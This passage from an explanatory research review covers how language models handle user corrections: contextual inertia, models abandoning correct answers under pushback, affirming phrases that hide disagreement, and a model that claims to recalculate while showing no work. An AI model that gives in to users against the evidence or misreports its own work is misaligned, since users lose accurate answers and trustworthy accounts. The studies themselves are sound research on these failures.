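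The effect persists in newer models. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on the same six kinds of task. When instructions arrived in pieces, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok scored highest with complete instructions but lost more than GPT-5.6 Luna, so a model that does well on a single prompt does not necessarily lose the least in conversation. The comparison did not include GPT-6.

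Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, disagree with Laban and Hayashi about the cause. They argue that the loss comes from a gap between what users intend and what models understand, not from a lack of capability. This partly fits Laban and Hayashi's own results, which showed only a modest loss of aptitude. But if unclear intent were the whole problem, a final message that spelled everything out should have recovered all of the loss, and it recovered only about half.

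### Corrections to earlier information

Chen and colleagues tested both added information and corrections, although corrections are harder to simulate. For corrections, they had GPT-4o replace key values in school mathematics problems with wrong ones. The model being tested first received the whole problem with the wrong values, and a simulated user then corrected them one at a time. After the last correction, the four small models answered between 58.5% and 81.4% of the problems correctly.

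Chen and colleagues use the term contextual inertia for a model's tendency to hold to its earlier reasoning even after the user has contradicted it. In one of their conversations, the user wants the cost of 12 physical therapy sessions of two hours each. Before learning the price, the model writes that if insurance covers 80%, the patient pays only 20%, though the user never mentioned insurance. When the user then gives the price as $125 an hour, the right answer is 24 hours × $125 = $3,000, but the model applies the 80% coverage it had assumed and answers $600.

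To find out how often a model's earlier responses cause later failures, the researchers collected failed conversations on problems that the model usually solved when it received all the information at once. GPT-4o then sorted the failures by cause and traced 70–90% of them to the model's earlier responses, which either contained an error or were correct but misleading. In the rest, the model had gone wrong only in its final turn. For o3 and GPT-5-mini, the share traced to earlier responses was also above 70%. These figures depend on GPT-4o's ability to identify one cause in a conversation where several things may have gone wrong.

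GPT-4o also rated how similar each final answer was to the one before it. Most were very similar, and equally so whether the final answer was right or wrong. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that models reuse earlier reasoning whether it is good or bad. Their rating scale weakens the argument because it counts an answer as strongly similar if it keeps the same logic and changes only the numbers, as a correct revision of the trip budget would.

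Two further tests more closely resemble a conversation in which a user keeps revising a request. In the first, the user gives all the details one by one, each with a wrong value, and then corrects them one by one. In the second, the user corrects each wrong detail immediately after giving it. The table shows the share of problems the models solved before any special training.

| Model | Whole problem first, then corrections | Details one by one, then corrections | Each detail corrected at once |
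|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 60.3% | 47.6% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.9% | 56.8% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 81.4% | 57.4% | 61.5% |

Correcting each mistake immediately didn't reliably help, even though it left the model less time to build on the wrong value. The mixed conversations were longer, so it is hard to know how much of the difference comes from the mixing.

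These simulated users have one fixed goal, and every correction brings the model closer to it. A real traveller might plan three nights, change to four, and go back to three after seeing the price. Each message would be right when it was sent, and the model would have to work out which one still applies. Chen and colleagues did not test this kind of change, where the outdated text comes from the user as well as from the model.

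### What makes the earlier conversation harmful?

A model's earlier responses can make its later answers worse, and the length they add to the context doesn't seem to be the reason. Li and colleagues took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every model response except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the last answer again. Because this also shortened the context, they ran a second version that repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original response. On 264 conversations, the average score rose by 0.069 with the short replacements and by 0.068 with the long ones.

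Repeated filler is probably easier to ignore than real text, so length may still matter in other ways. But the two-message conversations in Laban and Hayashi's study were too short for length to be a likely cause. Laban and Hayashi also had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate German documents two sentences at a time, and the scores did not fall. New sentences rarely require changes to the ones already translated, whereas a new condition in a mathematics problem can change the whole answer. However, the study's translation score is not very sensitive to errors that span several sentences.

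If wrong text in the context causes the trouble, deleting the model's earlier responses should help. In Li and colleagues' full set of 2,973 conversations, doing so raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577. That gain is only about a seventh of what these models lost on average by receiving instructions in pieces, so most of the loss remained even after the earlier answers were removed.

The average effect is small because large gains and losses offset each other. Replacing the responses raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that involved calling other software and lowered them by 0.133 on programming tasks. DeepSeek's overall score fell by 0.149. On tasks scored as right or wrong, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Deleting all the earlier responses removes useful work along with the mistakes. It may also leave some user messages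 that no longer make sense, such as a "yes" that answers a deleted question.

In everyday conversations, a model often needs little of what it wrote before. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) compared full and reduced contexts on real conversations, using three open reasoning models and one leading model. The models often answered equally well with one-sentence summaries in place of all earlier model responses, or with only the latest exchange. One reason is that 36.4% of the user messages could be understood without any earlier context. The correction "Four, not three" does need earlier context, but that might be only the budget directly above it.

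Choi and colleagues gave models the same logic-puzzle correction with and without the earlier dialogue, and found that the dialogue also had mixed effects. Models with the full history were better at keeping correct cells, and this advantage grew as the conversation went on. However, the full history harmed reasoning beyond the correction in Gemma and Llama, though not in Qwen. It also made Llama more likely to accept the correction itself in the early turns and less likely in the later ones.

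Choi and colleagues conjecture that the copying resembles the work of induction heads, components that earlier research identified in language models. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current text and repeat what followed it. If "Hotel: 3 ×" is followed by 120 in five earlier answers, a model that copies this way will tend to write 120 again. Copying keeps the correct rate of 120, but it would also keep a wrong 3. Choi and colleagues did not look inside the models to test their conjecture.

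Li and colleagues examined the internals of one model, Qwen3-14B, though they were not testing this conjecture. They compared responses whose replacement changed the outcome with those whose replacement did not. The model's attention to a response, a measure of how strongly it draws on that part of the context, did not distinguish the two groups. No other internal measure distinguished them consistently across tasks. Copying could still be part of the explanation, but there is no sign yet of a single mechanism behind all these failures.

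Choi and colleagues' comparison also can't show how much harm wrong text does, because both versions keep the latest answer, including its mistakes, in the context. They removed the older dialogue, some of which was correct.

### Does the first answer do most of the damage?

A model might be hard to correct mainly because it commits to an answer too early. Laban and Hayashi checked when each model first attempted a full answer in the programming and mathematics conversations. The average score was 30.9 when that attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. The trend was similar for nearly every model. But the models chose when to answer, and they may have waited more often on problems that were easier to discuss or had an obvious missing piece.

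Li and colleagues' replay method allows a better test because it changes one response at a time. They chose 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse than when it was given the complete instruction. In each, they replaced a single response with "Acknowledged" and had the model generate every later response again. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one such replacement improved the final score.

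Early commitment does not seem to be the main cause, because replacing earlier responses helped only slightly more than replacing later ones. The correlation between a response's position and the effect of replacing it was −0.139. In two-thirds of the conversations that could be improved, several different replacements worked. These conversations seem similar to the trip budget example, where the model could have recovered at turn 2, 3 or 4 if it had stopped using three nights.

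Some of the improvements were probably luck, because the group had selected conversations that went badly and given each about six new chances to go better. When they reran 60 of the strongest replacements two more times, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times, even at temperature 0.

When a request is incomplete, a model can avoid committing too early by waiting or asking a question before it answers. This remedy doesn't suit corrections. As Chen and colleagues point out, a user can correct an answer only after the model has given one, so the model has to be able to abandon it.

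### Training models to let go of old answers

Models may handle conversations badly for lack of practice, since developers often train and test them on complete, single prompts. If so, models should struggle even when the earlier text contains no mistakes, and training on conversations should help. Li and colleagues' results fit the first prediction, because a large loss remained after they removed the models' responses. Chen and colleagues' training method provides evidence on the second.

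They first collected conversations in which a model did worse than it would have with all the correct information in one prompt. During training, the model writes eight final answers to each conversation, and the training makes the better ones more likely. Each answer receives 1 point if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, plus a smaller reward based on what the model would have written without the conversation:

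R = Rᵥ + Rₛ / 8

Rᵥ is the point for a correct answer. For Rₛ, an untrained copy of the model takes the complete, corrected problem as a single prompt and assigns a probability to each token of the answer. Rₛ is the geometric mean of those probabilities. In the trip budget, the prompt would give the trip's length as four nights, so the copy would assign a high probability to "4 × 120" and a low one to "3 × 120". If an answer had three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, Rₛ would be (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/3), or about 0.43. If all three probabilities were 0.9, Rₛ would be 0.9.

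The training used only 500 or 600 conversations per model, all about school mathematics. The table gives the share of problems solved after the user had corrected the wrong values.

| Model | Before training | Trained on correctness alone | Trained on both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 60.3% | 73.4% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.9% | 83.6% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 81.4% | 88.2% | 89.8% |
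| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 58.5% | 62.0% | 64.0% |

Rewarding correct answers produced most of the improvement on corrections. The comparison with the single prompt added at most two points there and slightly lowered the 7B model's score. It helped more when information arrived in pieces, adding four to eight points in mathematics. On the mixed conversations with all the corrections at the end, the full method raised Qwen3-4B's score from 57.4% to 85.8%. The models also improved at programming conversations, which they had not trained on, and their scores on single mathematics prompts hardly changed.

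These gains show that small models can learn to use corrections better without becoming better at mathematics in general. They don't prove that a lack of practice caused the problem, since training could also suppress a copying habit that had another cause. Seeing more conversations also wasn't enough by itself, since three of the four models got worse at handling corrections when Chen and colleagues trained them to imitate correct final answers to conversations.

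The method also requires a single, complete prompt containing the corrected problem. The researchers could easily write one because they started from complete problems and knew the correct value of every detail. For the correction "four, not three", someone would first have to decide whether "four" refers to nights or meals. The training can therefore teach a model to act on a clear correction, but it gives the model little practice in interpreting an ambiguous one.

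## What happens when the user's correction is wrong?

A model that readily changes its answers when corrected may also change correct ones. If the trip in the budget lasts three nights but the user has counted its four days, the correction "four, not three" turns a correct 480 into a wrong 640. When the user then adds parking at 10 a night, the model answers 680 instead of 510. It has followed both of the user's instructions, so the user has little reason to check the result.

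The mistake can also reach later conversations if the product stores what users tell it. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested models with such memory systems and found that the mechanism that lets them take in corrections also leads them to adopt users' wrong beliefs. The models did this much less often when the simulated user had openly admitted the error.

### How well do people find errors in reasoning?

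People who check a chain of thought miss a fair number of errors. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning Through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen et al.) compared ordinary written reasoning with three interactive versions in a study of 125 participants.

| How participants saw the reasoning | Error detection rate | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
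| Interactive text | 80.6% | 60 seconds |
| Interactive program code | 82.5% | 60 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

Users of the graph were the fastest and most accurate, but they still missed about one error in seven. Users of the large hosted products see at most a summary of the reasoning, which gives them less information than any of these groups had.

One source of wrong corrections is users rejecting correct steps, which a detection rate leaves out because it covers only real errors. Another is misdiagnosis, where the user notices a real problem but blames the wrong step. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool that separates steps containing an original error from steps "polluted" by an earlier one. Without such a tool, a reader could easily correct a polluted step and leave its cause in place. One participant, who used the tool on a trace of 97 steps,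 found errors that the model had gone on to question and recompute. A reader who stopped early might have corrected something the model was about to revisit.

### How often do models abandon a correct answer?

Sycophancy is agreeing with a user against the evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) studies factual sycophancy, in which a model endorses a claim because the user appears to believe it, even though the model would otherwise recognise the claim as false. Experimenters usually let the model answer a question, have a simulated user object, and count how many right answers become wrong.

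Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, ran this test on four small open models, using questions about facts, common misconceptions and numerical problems. When the model was right, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" When the model was wrong, the user supplied supporting evidence, presented either as a reference note or as the user's own claim. The table gives averages over four sets of questions.

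| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers fixed after a note | Wrong answers fixed after the same note as the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Both Llama models abandoned right answers when challenged without evidence more often than they fixed wrong answers when given evidence. The rates behind the averages also varied widely between tasks. Gemma abandoned 20.0% of its right answers on numerical problems and 96.4% on a fact-checking task.

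Some of the much larger models of 2026 also give in to pushback. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven commercial models by replaying each conversation with and without a single line of pushback. Six of the models did an arithmetic task that required tracking two counters through a series of updates and comparing one with a threshold. When the user was fairly confident of the opposite answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer 68 to 75 percentage points more often than without the pushback. It also gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. In one conversation, Haiku had traced 54 rounds and reached the correct side of the threshold. After the user objected, it said it was recalculating but showed no work and gave a new, wrong value.

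Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded quite differently to the same objection, giving up wrong answers 51.1 points more often than right ones. It often redid the arithmetic. Without pushback, 15% of its replies contained visible calculations, compared with 70–91% under four of the six polite forms of pushback. Of the replies with calculations, 85–94% ended with the correct answer. A test that counted only changed answers would not distinguish Sonnet correcting its mistakes from Haiku giving in to the objection.

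It is hard to say whether models have become less sycophantic over time, because the result depends so much on how the user objects. Huang and Zhang also used 240 short moral stories to compare a user who states the opposite opinion with one who only disputes the answer. Stating the opposite opinion moved Sonnet 5 much more than the older Sonnet 4.6 (25.5 points versus 2.9), but disputing the answer moved Sonnet 5 less (4.0 points versus 15.2). Neither objection moved Claude Opus 5. Huang and Zhang added GPT-6 Astra too late to include it in the comparisons between models.

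In older tests, reported in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), larger models had sycophancy rates up to 81.4% lower than smaller models from the same family, and models optimised for reasoning had rates up to 21.6% lower than related models. But Sonnet 5 shows that a newer model doesn't necessarily do better on every kind of objection.

A wrong correction is more persuasive when it comes with an argument. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models wrong answers to probability exercises. These did the most damage when they came with a justification taken from another model's mistaken solution. A user does much the same when they paste one chatbot's wrong answer into another to correct it. Students are another likely source of wrong corrections, and *Position: Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* reports that models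 acting as tutors can give in to claims such as "my notes say I'm right".

Shapira and colleagues argue that seeking approval only partly explains sycophancy. They told GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's wrong belief swayed the models by similar amounts in both cases. A wrong claim attributed to an expert or a reference work swayed them far more than the user's own belief did. Shapira and colleagues think models revise answers in response to whatever appears in the context, and give a user's unsupported claims too much weight. This doesn't rule out the usual explanation, that models learn sycophancy from training on human ratings because people tend to prefer agreement. A model could learn to agree in general and do so even when the user won't see the answer.

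Users may also misjudge whether a model has accepted a wrong correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models often hide disagreement in affirming phrases when users state something false. In Lee's *Room to Reconsider* (2026), the small model OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its replies to a challenge with a concession such as "You're right" but abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers. So an acknowledgement does not show that a model has accepted such a correction, just as it did not show in Jiang and colleagues' experiments that a model would use a right one.

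### Do models notice wrong steps in their own reasoning?

A user who edits a chain of thought can put a mistake directly into the reasoning. Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, tested a similar situation by changing results in reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written. They added the altered text to the original question and introduced it as the model's "previous thought". One problem was 38,697,082 × 4,133,991, which is 159,973,388,714,262. The researchers changed a single digit near the middle, turning 388 into 389. R1 then worked through the multiplication again and reached the correct final addition:

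159,973,350,017,180 + 38,697,082

The model got every step right except the last, where it wrote the altered number as the total, apparently copying it instead of calculating the sum.

The group scored resistance on a scale where 0.5 means the model rejected the altered digit and 1 means it adopted it. On six word problems with one altered digit each, R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao scored 1.00, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.67 and o3-mini scored 0.50. Adopting the altered digit in two of the six problems would give o1's score of 0.67.

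Warnings had mixed effects. Kimi and Doubao still scored 1.00 when the prompt told them that the earlier thinking was wrong and to ignore it. R1 improved only to 0.83. Its score fell to 0.50 when the researchers began its answer for it with a statement that its previous thinking was incorrect. With so few problems, one answer can change a score by 0.08, so the differences between models are uncertain. The experiment also only approximates a direct edit, because the altered reasoning was in the user's message.

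Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, started the model's own reasoning with a faulty step, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and let it continue. On school mathematics problems, three R1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters openly fixed the error less than 6% of the time. In 55–78% of cases, they carried the error through to the end of their reasoning but then gave the correct final answer. Qwen3-4B openly fixed the error in 42.7% of cases, and in 81.9% on harder problems.

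Phan and colleagues take the silent recoveries as evidence that the models detect errors without mentioning them. When a user makes a wrong edit, the model may answer correctly but leave the mistake in the reasoning above. Models seem much worse at recovering from their own errors. On the original school problems, the 8-billion-parameter R1 model's reasoning reached a wrong conclusion in 17.5% of cases, and its final answer was right in only about a ninth of those. A planted error such as 3 + 4 = 6 is easy to spot, whereas a model's own errors tend to occur where its abilities are weakest. Many user mistakes are probably harder to spot than the planted error but easier than the model's own.

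A model is more likely to challenge an error if someone else appears to have made it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own text, and compared how often the model still reached the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own text / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that reached the right answer 80% of the time when the user made the error, but 28% of the time when the error was in its own text, would have a blind spot of 1 − 28/80 = 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot in the open models by 89.3%, so they could correct themselves but weren't doing so.

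In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they asked models to check a wrong claim. Across 30 mathematics problems, Llama-3.3-70B never openly rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's own thinking, but did so in 60% of problems when the researchers repeated it in a user message. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 53.3% to 93.3%. The models often worked out the right answer silently in either case, so repeating the claim in a user message mainly made them more likely to point out the error.

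A wrong number typed into the model's reasoning may therefore attract less open criticism than the same number in a message. The sycophancy experiments, where messages easily led models astray, seem to contradict this, but Chen, Su and colleagues told the models to check the claim. Those models adopted it at most 3.3% of the time, and a single instruction to trust the claim without verifying it removed their resistance. A user who writes "four, not three" has not asked for a check, and the message may work more like an instruction to trust the new number.

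A model can also be less likely to give up a wrong answer when the answer comes with complete but faulty working. Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 calculations with one corrupted round and then had the user dispute the result. The model gave up the wrong answer 29 to 41 percentage points less often than when the answer appeared without working. It still distinguished good working from bad to some extent. It corrected the faulty calculation in 57% of replies to one form of dispute and 38% to another, but abandoned a correct calculation in only 6% and 4%. On a new set of problems, it was less clear that correct working protected the answer.

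### The trade-off between accepting and resisting

Developers can make a model less sycophantic by training it to keep its answer when a user objects. Ma and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B on the fact-checking task. The share of right answers it abandoned fell by 32.9 points, but the share of wrong answers it fixed when given evidence also fell, by about 50 points. On numerical problems, training the same model to accept evidence raised the share of wrong answers it fixed by 15.0 points, but also raised the share of right answers it abandoned by 11.7 points.

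An earlier comparison in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) found a similar problem: models trained on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4–46.7% of valid corrections. Training only on acceptance can cause the opposite problem. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), models trained on conversations in which a user gives the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it also learned to confirm wrong answers. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* used only valid corrections in training, so a model could have earned some of its reward by learning to agree.

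The same pattern appears across models without special training. Shapira and colleagues gave models suggestions that contradicted their first answers. Half of the suggestions were right. Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions when they came from the user and 27% when they came from a source described as reliable. Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%, respectively. Opus therefore looks much better at resisting wrong suggestions, but also much more stubborn about right ones. Instructions against sycophancy lowered adoption from both sources, even though they mentioned only the user.

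Lee's experiment shows when giving way helps or hurts overall. The user answers every response with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", whether it is right or not. If a is the share of answers that are right at first, k the share of right answers the model abandons, and c the share of wrong answers it fixes, accuracy changes by

Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

Qwen3-4B initially answered 66 of every 100 questions correctly. It then abandoned about 9 of those right answers (13.6%) and fixed about 15 of the 34 wrong ones (43.2%), for a net gain of nearly 6, even though the user had given it no information. At these rates, gains and losses balance when the initial accuracy is 43.2 / (43.2 + 13.6), or 76%. A model that began with 90 right answers would lose about 12 and gain about 4.

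These numbers depend on how much the model is allowed to write before it answers again. When Lee limited Qwen3-4B to 96 tokens, it fixed only 12.3% of its wrong answers and accuracy fell slightly. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges with no new information make models abandon correct answers without helping them fix wrong ones. Short replies could partly explain why this finding differs from the earlier numbers, though Lee tested only small models on multiple-choice questions.

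Letting the model reason before it answers is also the most promising way out of the trade-off. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open models under pressure from other models instead of users. The strongest previously published remedy increased resistance to wrong answers by 7.9 points on general-knowledge questions but reduced acceptance of right ones by 15.3. Asking the model to work through the question first improved resistance by 7.2 points and acceptance by 9.6, but only in subjects where the models could reliably derive the answer. On difficult science questions and factual recall, it improved one and worsened the other, as the other remedies did. Sonnet 4.6's recalculations fit this result, because a model can recompute 3 × 120 but can't work out by reasoning how long a particular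 traveller is staying.

Training models on examples of both resisting pressure and accepting evidence helps somewhat, but when Ma and colleagues tried it, the two abilities did not improve together in 7 of 16 combinations of model and task. SMART, the reinforcement-learning method in the 2025 comparison, did better on its own tests, which used older models. Models trained with it accepted between 64.8% and 79.6% of valid corrections while also resisting wrong ones. A related approach, in *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025), trains models to recover from reasoning that already contains an error.

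A score that measures only one side of the trade-off can make a bad model look good. A model that copied every value from the user would get a perfect score on Choi and colleagues' feedback acceptance ratio, and a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score for resisting pressure. A single rate that combines changes from wrong to right with changes from right to wrong doesn't solve this problem. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and *PARROT* (2025) reports their overall sycophancy rate as near 58%. Most of those changes went from wrong to right, which many people would call successful corrections. *It agrees because you pushed back*, a guide for general readers, gives the rate of changes from right to wrong as 14.66%.

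*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports regressive sycophancy (changing a right answer to a wrong one) separately from progressive sycophancy (changing a wrong answer to a right one). Sinha (2026), in *SycoBench-600*, tests whether a model accepts correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones. Across seven widely used assistants, a willingness to update did not by itself mean that a model could distinguish correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

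### When the user's word settles the matter

In all these experiments on wrong corrections, something other than the user determines the right answer. But many corrections concern what the user wants, so the model has no evidence to weigh against them. If the traveller hasn't booked anything yet and writes "four, not three", the trip lasts four nights because the traveller has decided so. A model that defended three nights would be wrong, even if it scored well for resisting wrong corrections. Under the definition Shapira and colleagues use, accepting the change is not factual sycophancy, because the model is not endorsing anything false.

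Personal feedback comes up in a large share of real conversations, judging by how much of it Don-Yehiya and colleagues had to leave out of their study. Training a model to resist unsupported corrections could easily make it worse at handling such feedback, since people rarely give evidence for what they want.

The same words can express a factual claim or a preference. If the user has pasted a booking for three nights, "four, not three" might be a miscount or a change of plan, and the model may need to ask which. A single message can also contain both. A user who wants four nights and says the hotel will cost 360 can decide how many nights to stay, but is wrong about the price, because four nights at 120 cost 480.

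A model can be too agreeable even when there is no correct answer to check against. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ELEPHANT* that earlier tests cover only stated beliefs that researchers can compare with known facts. They call excessive protection of the image users want to have of themselves "social sycophancy". If a traveller decides to spend more than planned, the model should budget for it but does not have to call the decision wise.

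## What happens when a correction arrives while the model is still reasoning?

A user who interrupts the model's budget calculation after "The trip lasts 3 nights" might prevent a wrong total, but the model then has to continue from unfinished reasoning that already contains the mistake.

### How software handles the message

A model can't take in a new message by itself while it generates text. The software around it stops generation, adds the user's words to the context and runs the model again. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, write this as two stages:

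M(q) → r₁, then M(q, r₁, u) → (r₂, a)

Here q is the question, r₁ is the reasoning before the interruption, u is the user's update, r₂ is the reasoning after the update, and a is the final answer. If the interruption comes after line 2 of the budget, r₁ contains "3 nights" and "3 × 120 = 360", and the model reads both alongside the user's "four".

The software can also hold the message until the model has finished, or discard the partial reasoning and start again. Suppose "four, not three" arrives after line 2. If the software holds the message, the model writes the remaining two lines and then four new ones, for a total of eight. A restart takes six lines, two discarded and four new. Inserting the message also takes six, because every line depends on the number of nights. If the user had instead written "meals are 50 a night", the first two lines would still be right, and with insertion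 the model could reach the correct total of 510 in four lines. Insertion takes fewer lines than a restart only when some of the earlier reasoning is still correct.

*SteerSearch* (2026) studies models that look up information while they reason. Its goal is for an interrupted model to answer the newest request and reuse whatever it has already found that still applies.

Commercial products mostly hold the correction or insert it, and Replit and GitHub let the user or developer choose between the two. To discard the reasoning, the user usually has to stop the run and send a corrected request. Wu and colleagues call this the standard method and consider it wasteful. They also mention SillyTavern and text-generation-webui, two programs for people who run models themselves, which have improvised ways to interrupt, such as opening a new user turn or restarting. The companies' documentation explains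 when a message reaches the model, but not how well the model will use it.

### New information partway through a problem

Wu and colleagues tested this on open models, mainly Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. The problems came from two sets of easier mathematics questions (GSM8K and MATH-500), the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, and a set of programming tasks (LiveCodeBench). They let each model finish its reasoning once, cut the text between 10% and 90% of the way through, inserted a message and had the model continue.

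To make sure each correction mattered, the researchers altered the original problem and then used the message to restore it. In one altered problem, the top 12 students from each of four grades try an escape room in groups of six, for 45 minutes per group. That makes 48 students, eight groups and 360 minutes. The message changes this to the top 10 students from each grade and groups of eight, so the right answer is 40 students, five groups and 225 minutes. GPT-5 drafted the changes and the researchers checked every one. When given the altered problems without any message, the models almost never produced the original answers, so they were probably not reciting them from memory.

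Inserting the correction often lowered accuracy, by up to 60% when it came late. Sorting the interruptions by the amount of text already written, instead of by the percentage of reasoning completed, showed the same pattern. When a correction comes late, the model has already written more reasoning that can outweigh it, and has more to rework.

Roughly 80% of the errors after an update, measured at the 30% point, came from what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt, in which the model fails to validate and incorporate the new information. The name is slightly odd, because the model doubts the update rather than itself. In one programming task, the update changed the lowest judges' score from 0 to 1. The model quoted the update, noted that it contradicted the original problem, and went back and forth between the two.

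The 80% figure relies on GPT-5's sorting, although GPT-5 agreed with human labels in 88% of 50 sampled cases. Self-doubt was more common in mathematics than in programming. GPT-OSS showed very little of it, so the figure can't be typical of every model.

### Who seems to have written the correction

In these tests, the researchers placed the message inside the model's reasoning, between markers described in its instructions. They then tried adding a few sentences in the model's voice, stating that it had verified that the update came from the user and that it needed to revise its reasoning. This removed the losses on GSM8K and MATH-500 and reduced them on the harder sets, though Qwen3 still struggled with programming tasks. A paraphrase of these sentences worked about equally well.

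An ordinary user message, which ends the reasoning and opens a new turn, worked better than the bare insertion but slightly worse than the insertion with the added sentences. Both the user message and the added sentences make it clearer that the user wrote the update. This suggests the models sometimes rejected the bare insertion because they could not identify its source, although Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation separately. Opening a new turn also often made Qwen3 and Magistral fail to follow the required format.

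Every update in the study was correct and necessary, so a model that accepted anything would have done well. If a developer attached the added sentences to every interruption, the model might be less likely to question a user who had miscounted the nights. Chen, Su and colleagues' models similarly stopped resisting wrong claims once told to trust them.

With the added sentences, continuing usually used fewer tokens than starting again. On programming tasks, GPT-OSS never used more than 110% of the tokens it needed without an interruption, even for late updates. Restarting 90% of the way through would use about 190%. But a restart gives the model the corrected problem from the beginning, so its accuracy should be close to that of an uninterrupted run. That may well justify the extra tokens when the problem is hard and the correction comes late.

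Exactly where the model is interrupted seems to matter less. When the group interrupted Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, the results followed the same trends whether they stopped it mid-sentence or let it finish its paragraph first. OpenAI's practice of finishing the current piece of output may therefore do little by itself to improve accuracy.

Users also interrupt to ask a model to hurry. When told to speed up, some models stopped reasoning almost immediately, and accuracy on hard problems fell by up to 30%. When forced to stop reasoning, they often continued it in the answer. Adding a request for speed to a correction did not significantly change accuracy.

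Larger models have this problem too, but very small ones do much worse. On the easier mathematics problems, the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3 kept their original accuracy after an update, while the 1.7B version lost up to 75% of its original accuracy. Wu and colleagues couldn't interrupt closed models in the same way, so they switched off GPT-5.4-Mini's internal reasoning and asked it to write its thinking in the answer instead. The model also showed self-doubt, but it performed far below its normal level in this setup. They did not test GPT-6.

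### Pausing where the model hesitates

A system can pause the model at words that signal doubt, instead of leaving the timing to the user. *Beyond Model Scaling* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Think-with-Me, which stops generation at words such as "wait" that often introduce a check or a new approach. In the paper's analysis of competition problems, continuing past "wait" raised accuracy if the model had not yet found the right answer and lowered it if it had.

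At each pause, a person or a second model judges whether the reasoning is sound and whether it has reached an answer. The feedback may be an instruction to stop, continue or fix something. The software places it between special markers, and the reasoning model resumes. After ten rounds, the software ends the reasoning. *Intervene When It Doubts* presents what appears to be the same method under the name Conjunction-Guided Intervention.

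Wang and colleagues trained a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, to work this way. For each practice problem, it wrote eight solutions with pauses and feedback, and the training made the better ones more likely. A solution earned 1 point for a correct answer, 1 point for the right format, and a length score:

0.5 − (L − Lₘᵢₙ) / (Lₘₐₓ − Lₘᵢₙ)

L is the solution's length, and the other two values are the shortest and longest lengths among the eight solutions. If the lengths range from 600 to 1,400 tokens, a correct solution of 800 tokens scores 0.5 − 200/800 = 0.25 for length and 2.25 overall. A wrong answer gets no bonus for being short, though it can still lose points for being long.

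The training was essential because feedback intended to help made the original model worse, much as Wu and colleagues' updates did. On the 2024 AIME, the original model solved 40.0% of problems alone and only 33.8% with pauses and feedback. After training, it solved 73.9% with feedback. On MATH-500, the corresponding figures were 84.1%, 75.2% and 90.6%.

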